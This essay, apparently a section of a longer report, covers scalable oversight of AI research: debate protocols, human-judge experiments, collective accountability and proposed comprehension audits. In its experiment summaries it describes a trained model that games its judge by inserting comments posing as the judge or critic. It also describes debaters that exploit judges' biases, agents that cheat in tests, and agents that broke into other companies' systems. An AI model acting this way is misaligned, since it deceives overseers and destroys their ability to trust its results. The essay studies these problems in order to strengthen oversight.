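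The method also does little to help anyone understand the whole. By design, the people who answer the smaller questions each understand only one piece, and the person at the top may see only their answers.

### How debate leads a judge to a flaw

In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers, and training rewards the one that convinces a judge. Each system therefore has a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to decide which questions to ask.

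*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a large code change. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value, and the code's author defends the function by tracing the calculation. The critic then objects to one step, which uses code from a shared library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A human judge can look up the version and settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the change. The fault comes from how the code and the live system combine, so debate can find this kind of fault if the critic has access to both.

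The mathematical case for debate is that the judge has to read very little. Suppose a full justification of the code splits into ten claims, each of those into ten more, and so on for six levels, so that the bottom level has a million claims. If the code is wrong, at least one claim at each level must be false, and a good critic can follow the false claims down until the judge has to check only one of the million.

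In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, a judge with limited time who reads a proof from one adviser can settle the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

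### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

Perfect debaters have unlimited computing power, whereas real ones may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Take RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime, pick some number X, and split the claim in two:

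1. No number from 2 to X divides it.
2. No number between X and its square root divides it.

Exactly one of these statements is false, because the smaller factor must lie in one range or the other. But the honest debater can't tell which. A debater that could always tell could find the factor by bisection, which would break a widely used kind of encryption.

A judge might be suspicious of this particular argument, but in experiments published in 2020, people defending wrong answers to physics problems did something similar with arguments that looked much like honest ones. Requiring debaters to write out their arguments in full, in steps a person can check, doesn't always help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when a version that another AI could check is short.

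Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give both statements a probability of 50%. Neither debater knows where the factor is, so the prover can't show that either estimate is wrong, and it loses.

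The method accepts only *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. It therefore rejects some correct arguments that depend on a delicate chain of steps. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the paper's authors later found and corrected.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a successor protocol that lets the critic attack fragile arguments directly. Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. One debater lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting that test. If the claim is false, no more than half really do, so at least a quarter of the listed papers don't belong there. A critic that checks ten of them at random has about a 94% chance of finding one that doesn't. But if the debater lists 50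 out of 99 papers, a single wrong entry can reverse the majority, and a critic that checks ten of those 50 has only a 20% chance of finding it. Under the new rules, the critic can win by showing that the argument is this fragile.

That objection would have worked against the two-point gain, because 20 answers out of 1,000 accounted for all of it, and the critic wouldn't have needed to know which 20. But a real two-point gain would also depend on only 20 answers, so a company that applied the rule strictly would reject many real improvements.

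The theory also assumes that people can recognize when a conclusion doesn't follow from the smaller claims. In the two-point example, a critic that checked the teams' claims one at a time would have found nothing wrong. To show that the connection between the claims was faulty, it would have needed the records of both the data team and the evaluation team.

### Experiments with real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and several AI models as judges. Some judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technical topics. For comparison, others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, whether or not that answer was right. About half of the people in each group started with a false belief about their topic. The table shows how often judges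 chose the correct one of two statements. The AI models in the table had not been given false beliefs.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

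The changes were statistically significant for people in the debate group, GPT-5.2 and Gemma. Debate helped people, but they still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The debate group happened to start lower than the group with a single adviser. With only about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the nine-point difference between them at the end could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

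The comparison with a single adviser matters because most people use AI that way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. So is a manager who questions an agent about its own results. In earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

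Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related point that their debate had not covered, which comes closer to testing understanding. These participants were right 58.4% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 67%). The researchers see this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the participants could also have been guessing. Debate may have changed people's minds on one point without teaching them much about the subject.

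Judges also respond to how debaters argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The side accusing an innocent suspect used the devices as often as the other side did. The researchers kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge, so devices chosen without this filter would probably have less effect. But training debaters to win could also select for devices that sway judges.

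In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and eventually did so in nearly all its answers. The judge's scores rose while the model's accuracy fell. With a critic that trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. When trained with the correct answers, the model reached 77.3%.

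The critic's arguments had word limits of up to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, and a fault in how several parts combine is likely to need more explanation than most.

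### Relying on AI review without understanding the work

One argument for accepting an AI reviewer's verdict without following its reasons is that people are often worse judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the larger commercial models were right 79% to 96% of the time after a debate if nobody had given them false beliefs, compared with 58% for people. The models' training data probably covered the topics, but an AI research reviewer would often have that advantage too. Nobody can read everything that agents produce, so work that an AI doesn't review will often go unreviewed.

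People also rely sensibly on many things they don't understand. Few navigators know why the three-minute rule for a ship's speed works, but generations have used it successfully. A research group can build a similar track record for an AI reviewer by planting faults and counting how many it finds.

But that record applies only to faults like the planted ones, and only to the reviewer the group tested. Companies replace their models several times a year, and agents may learn to fool a reviewer that helps train them. A reviewer may also share the author's mistakes. Ding and colleagues argue that a discovery is trustworthy when an outside verifier, rather than the model itself, decides what counts. They cite ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated itself. Models have improved greatly since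 then, but a better model also produces errors that are harder to find.

The objection most relevant to partitioned understanding is that somebody has to decide what the reviewer should look at. A manager who doesn't understand the project may not realize that the evaluation team's records are relevant to the data. If the reviewer then reports no faults, the manager can't tell whether the work is sound or the reviewer never saw those records. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes a more ambitious hope, that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, a human will have fully understood why it is correct, but judges who are right 58% of the time are far from that.

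People probably need to understand a result better when they are less likely to find out that it is wrong. When routine code fails, users usually notice, so a group can learn how often its AI reviewer misses bugs and rely on it accordingly. If a reviewer wrongly accepts evidence that a model is safe, the group may not find out until the model does harm. Before acting on a conclusion that a model is safe, the person in charge should at least be able to explain the most serious objection an AI critic raised and why it fails.

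## Who answers for the whole, and how their understanding can be tested

A manager who can explain a critic's best objection still takes most of the project on trust, and so does everyone who worked on it. This was true of large scientific collaborations long before AI agents joined them. Philosophers have argued for decades about what members of these collaborations can claim to know and who has to answer for the result.

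### Knowing something through other people

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts with everyday beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Most people who believe this have never examined the evidence, and many could not judge it if they did. Hardwig argues that their belief is still rational if they have good reason to think someone else has good reasons for it. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder beliefs, because they could investigate so little.

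Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it.

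Hardwig reduces such a project to five people:

- A knows *m*.
- B knows *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that if *m* is true, so is *o*.
- D knows that B knows *n* and C knows *o*, and that if *n* and *o* are true, so is *p*.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

Hardwig thinks it would be absurd to say that research like this never produces knowledge, which leaves two options for who knows *p*. Either D and E know *p* without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the five know *p* as a group, although no member can say "I know". Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader, but suggests that "we know" may be easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower has the evidence.

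For overseeing research, D's job matters more than the choice between "I" and "we". D can take *n* and *o* on trust, but has to know that together they establish *p*. In the two-point example, the teams' separate findings were true, but together they did not establish that the new model was better at science. The company had people in the positions of A, B and C, and a manager in E's position, but nobody who could do D's job of defending the inference from the findings to the conclusion.

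The two-point example, in which everyone was trustworthy, also illustrates the claim in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* that the trustworthiness of a research group does not depend only on the trustworthiness of its members.

### Who is accountable when nobody can vouch for everything

Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg have studied what they call *radically collaborative* research, in which specialists at many sites contribute parts that the others can't check. *Author TBD* (Kukla, 2012) argues that such research in medicine is "in an important sense unauthored". Ghostwriting, where someone other than the named authors writes the paper, therefore departs less from normal practice than the scandals about it suggest.

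In a 2014 paper, the three philosophers add that collaborators' different values and interests affect their methods. For example, a data engineer may keep doubtful training examples to avoid losing good ones, while an evaluator throws out every doubtful test question. Both choices are defensible, but the final score depends on a mixture of standards that nobody chose. The philosophers propose that collaborations describe themselves explicitly, including how members' interests may have shaped the work. This might be easier with AI agents than with people, since a company has its agents' instructions on file, although it may not know what aims they picked up in training.

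Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg have also considered treating the group as the author. In *Scientific Collaboration and Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book where they discuss this, Kasirzadeh points out that the relationship between the group and its members then causes problems. In *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, Palermos (2022) notes that several philosophers deny that a group can bear responsibility at all.

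Bertolotti (2017), in *Science-Like Gossip, or Gossip-Like Science?*, reports the philosopher Søren Klausen's view that accountability is useful but not essential to scientific knowledge. Bertolotti has no argument against this, but wonders how one would then tell science from gossip. Gossip usually starts with someone who saw something and could answer for it, but once "everybody knows" it, nobody is expected to answer for it. The same could happen within an afternoon to a claim in notes shared by a thousand agents. Klausen is probably right that a finding can be well supported even if nobody is accountable for it, but without a person to ask, it is harder to check whether the support is still there.

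Medical journals' international guidelines are stricter, at least on paper, and require every author to accept accountability for all aspects of the work. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that nobody, including the lead author, could do this for a growing number of important papers. Levy considers a weaker reading, in which authors only have to make sure that someone investigates any doubts, but a coordinator who took no part in the research could do that.

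Levy sees three options. Journals could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, enforce it even though many papers would then have no authors, or hold each author accountable only for their own contribution. The third option would disrupt current practice least, and it resembles how research groups already divide responsibility. But nobody would be accountable for the inference that connects the contributions.

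### When the trusted expert is an AI agent

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, says an AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Levy agrees that AI systems can't take responsibility for a paper, but points out that many human co-authors can't either. Trusting an AI agent still differs from trusting a human colleague in several ways.

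A research group can have better evidence about an agent's competence than most patients have about their doctor's. It can give the same model thousands of tasks with known answers and count the mistakes. Hardwig would say that this record is evidence about the expert, not the result. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, uses probability theory to argue that it can be both, so that an expert's report makes the result itself more likely to be true. Either way, the record covers only tasks like the ones in the test, and the group needs a new record when the company replaces the model.

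Hardwig allows laypeople to reject an expert's word if the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. This exception matters more for laypeople than for the expert's peers, who can test the arguments themselves. Laypeople need it mostly in unusual cases with human experts, but they have to consider it routinely with agents, since even the best model in Gray Swan's tests sometimes cheated. A manager who can't follow the work needs some evidence that did not come from the agent.

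Hardwig also points out that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and that checking one expert by asking another only makes the chain longer. Adding an AI reviewer does the same. In a chain of agents, the session that examined the data may have ended weeks ago, leaving only its logs. Before an important decision, someone should trace at least one such chain back to the raw records.

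Finally, an agent has no career to lose. Bertolotti observes that science thrives on mistakes, but a scientist who leads a failed research programme may never get another one. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but that doesn't give the model a scientist's reason to be careful. Bodkin and colleagues therefore hold the people who directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

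### People whose job is the whole

Other industries employ *systems engineers* to look after how the parts fit together. They keep track of what the whole system has to do, what each part must therefore do, and what the parts pass to one another, including the units. In 2012 Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published a survey of nearly 150 development projects, mostly in defence. Projects that did more systems engineering performed better on cost, schedule and technical goals. But the data were self-reported, and well-run projects may be more likely both to do systems engineering and to succeed.

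Before the *Challenger* accident, the boosters' own manager could waive the O-ring launch restriction. After the loss of *Columbia*, the accident board told NASA to create an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. It would have its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA gave the new authority to its chief engineer.

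In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might break off the fuel tank again. The administrator overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely, though that doesn't show who was right. Their objections did reach the person making the decision, unlike the engineers' objections to launching *Challenger*.

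The shuttle's later record is weak evidence of whether the authority made it safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights and lost none in the remaining 22. At the earlier loss rate, the chance of 22 safe flights was (111/113)²², or about 68%, so NASA would probably have had the same record without any improvement.

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Preparing one should force someone to write down the kind of inference that was missing in the two-point example, but it can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of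 service must be safe.

The evidence for these roles is therefore mostly case histories and correlations, as it is for the evaluator on a ship. An AI company that creates such a role should also avoid making the person in it the only check. Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to a few people. These roles also don't help much if the people in them don't understand the work.

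### How a comprehension audit works

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), as described by Bodkin and colleagues, suggest that human oversight stops being meaningful below a certain level of understanding, which they call the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. They would periodically test people without AI help and have institutions take corrective action when understanding falls too low. They assume a sharp threshold, but oversight may well get worse gradually, and a decision to release a model surely requires more understanding than a decision to rerun a small experiment.

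Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure, the *comprehension audit*, an independent oral examination of whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Each audit covers one *contribution*, such as a finished experiment with its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs.

Auditors with access to the company's code, plans and experiments choose contributions that are important or new, or that show signs of little human attention. They also pick some at random to measure trends. They then study the work without telling the people responsible for it. Auditors may use AI to learn about the work, but must understand it well enough to run the examination themselves. They can drop a case if they find good evidence that the people responsible understand the work or that it poses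 little risk, unless they picked it at random.

The auditors tell the team about the audit only when they schedule the meeting, which must be too soon for anyone to learn what they didn't already understand. The team proposes who will attend, and the auditors can require others who played a material part. If the team misses the deadline, its contribution faces the same restrictions as a failed one until the meeting takes place.

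The oral examination lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say if they learned something only after approving the work. The auditors test three depths of understanding.

| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, what the team did and why |
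| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, where contributors need to know no more than the industry generally does |

Follow-up questions are essential. In a fictional case that Claude Fable drafted for the proposal, a team has built software that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader describes the design well and says the software leaves out any run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this. The code instead fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a crashed run could beat runs that finished. Nobody present knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

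The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas, or gaps left by someone who has moved on, and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap results in a failure. The grade measures understanding, not the quality of the research. In another fictional case, an engineer discards an odd test result for a poor reason but still passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the engineer can explain what happened and what was decided.

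**Consequences.** After a failure, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have verified the fix. If failures recur or occur in critical systems, the responsible unit can lose its permission to release anything and can be forced to withdraw earlier releases.

Contributors can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The restrictions stay in force in the meantime. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second examination would give the team extra time to study.

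### How many audits a company needs

The number of random audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, one chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For auditors to have a chance *d* of finding at least one failure,

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = d

Moving the terms around and taking logarithms gives

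n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

At a 10% failure rate, 7 audits give a 50% chance of detection (ln(0.5)/ln(0.9) = 6.6, rounded up), 22 give a 90% chance, and 44 give a 99% chance. Bodkin and colleagues report the same figures.

The formula assumes that the auditors recognize every failure they examine. If they recognize only 70% of them, the effective failure rate is 7%, and a 90% chance of detection takes 32 audits instead of 22. It also assumes that failures are independent, but members of one team are likely to share habits, so ten audits of one team would reveal less about the company than one audit in each of ten teams.

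Random audits are much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding rare gaps. If only 1% of contributions would fail an audit, auditors would need to check 230 to have a 90% chance of finding one. At two a week, the pace Bodkin and colleagues suggest for a trial, that would take more than two years. To find rare gaps sooner, auditors would have to rely on warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its reviewers' comments become sparse.

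### What a pass establishes

Contributors can pass as a group, as long as at least one of them answers each question adequately. Bodkin and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to expect one person to answer for everything in a large AI project. That seems right, but it means that a team can pass even if each member understands only part of the work. A pass does make it less likely that only an agent understands some important part.

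The two-point example would have been difficult for the auditors. If they had examined the data team about the new dataset, the team might have failed because it didn't know that the agent had reworded the exercises. If the team did know, it could have explained every decision and passed, since it had no access to information about where the test questions came from. The project went wrong in concluding that the new model was better at science, and the standard is less demanding there because it requires only familiarity with findings and their analysis.

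The auditors might have caught the error. While preparing, they could have read both the list of data sources and the history of the test questions, which nobody else in the company had done. But the company would have had to give them access to both.

Auditors could also require one named person to say what might make the conclusion false even if every part of the work is sound. The manager in the two-point example might have said that the model could have seen the test questions before, and would then have had a reason to ask someone to check. Answering takes some knowledge of how such conclusions fail, but not detailed knowledge of the code.

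No company has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of at least 22 audits over three months, without binding consequences. Two auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. If they found few gaps, the trial could not show whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy. The trial could test this by also examining some researchers on a project they had not worked on and had spent only a day reading about, without telling the auditors which researchers these were. If these researchers passed, the examination would be too easy.

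### Evaluators who already work inside the companies

Comprehension audits need outsiders who know a company well, and two companies have begun to give such people access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, an arrangement the company compares to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

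In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company's commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work. The evaluators could add this testing without much new access, though it would occupy two of them full time. Redaction might be less of a problem than it was for METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace, where it hid most of the key evidence from readers. A detailed account of what a team failed to explain could reveal trade secrets, but the numbers of audits and failures in each part of the company would reveal very little.

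### What the law requires

In some fields, the law already requires particular people to know what they are responsible for. Operators of American nuclear reactors must pass licensing examinations. In the European Union, a *qualified person* must certify each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. The chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies must personally certify their companies' financial reports. As Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, it is harder to examine people on AI than on a reactor, because the theory behind AI is much less developed.

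The closest rule for AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, but doesn't specify how well they must understand this. It covers oversight of a system in use, not the research that produced it. American bank regulators have long expected banks to document and validate their models, but their 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing.

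State laws are moving towards outside checks. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework would test understanding only if the framework required such a test. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for advanced AI that makes continued development depend on staff showing that they understand what they are building.

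### Objections to comprehension audits

Audits might produce scapegoats. Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* describes a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the pilots of Air France 447. Bodkin and colleagues reply that their audits cover only what contributors should be able to understand and control, that responsibility is collective, and that failing an audit must not affect anyone's performance review. After a failure, an executive must make sure the problem is fixed.

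These protections are sensible, but they are in tension with another benefit the proposal claims, that people will study their work more carefully because they feel accountable for it. The evidence for that effect among pilots was mixed, and the effect may be weaker still if people who fail face no consequences. Colleagues will also know whose project delayed a release. To make scapegoating less likely, the audit report could state how much work the team had to review and in how many hours. If an engineer had two seconds for each line of code, the report should direct attention to whoever set that pace.

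Auditors may also depend on money or continued access from the companies they examine. Bodkin and colleagues propose that an outside body certify auditors, and in the strongest version of their proposal, the company could not choose its own auditor. But there are few leading AI companies and few qualified auditors. An auditor who loses access to one company loses a large part of the available work, even if a regulator appointed them.

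Competition tempts companies to weaken the audits, because a company that pauses a release after a failed examination loses time to rivals that hold no examinations. Bodkin and colleagues answer that publishing the results would discourage this, and that a company's leaders have their own reasons to keep understanding its research. Those incentives seem weak when competition is close. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after its agents had already broken into other companies' systems, whereas a failed oral examination may be the only sign that anything is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues' other answer, a legal requirement that applies to every competitor, is more convincing.

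The proposed trial would take only about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting the auditors' training and access. Delayed releases would probably cost a company far more than those hours, but the company could limit the delays by auditing a contribution before other work depends on it.

Some developers question whether people need to understand the research at all, and aim to automate it completely. Bodkin and colleagues reply that these developers describe safety as an unsolved problem, so people should stay in charge until someone makes a strong safety case for doing without them. That burden of proof is reasonable, but it doesn't show that 45 hours of an auditor's time would prevent more harm than the same hours spent planting errors to test an AI reviewer. A company could compare the two by randomly assigning projects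 to one or the other and counting the serious defects found later, but it would need far more than 22 projects.
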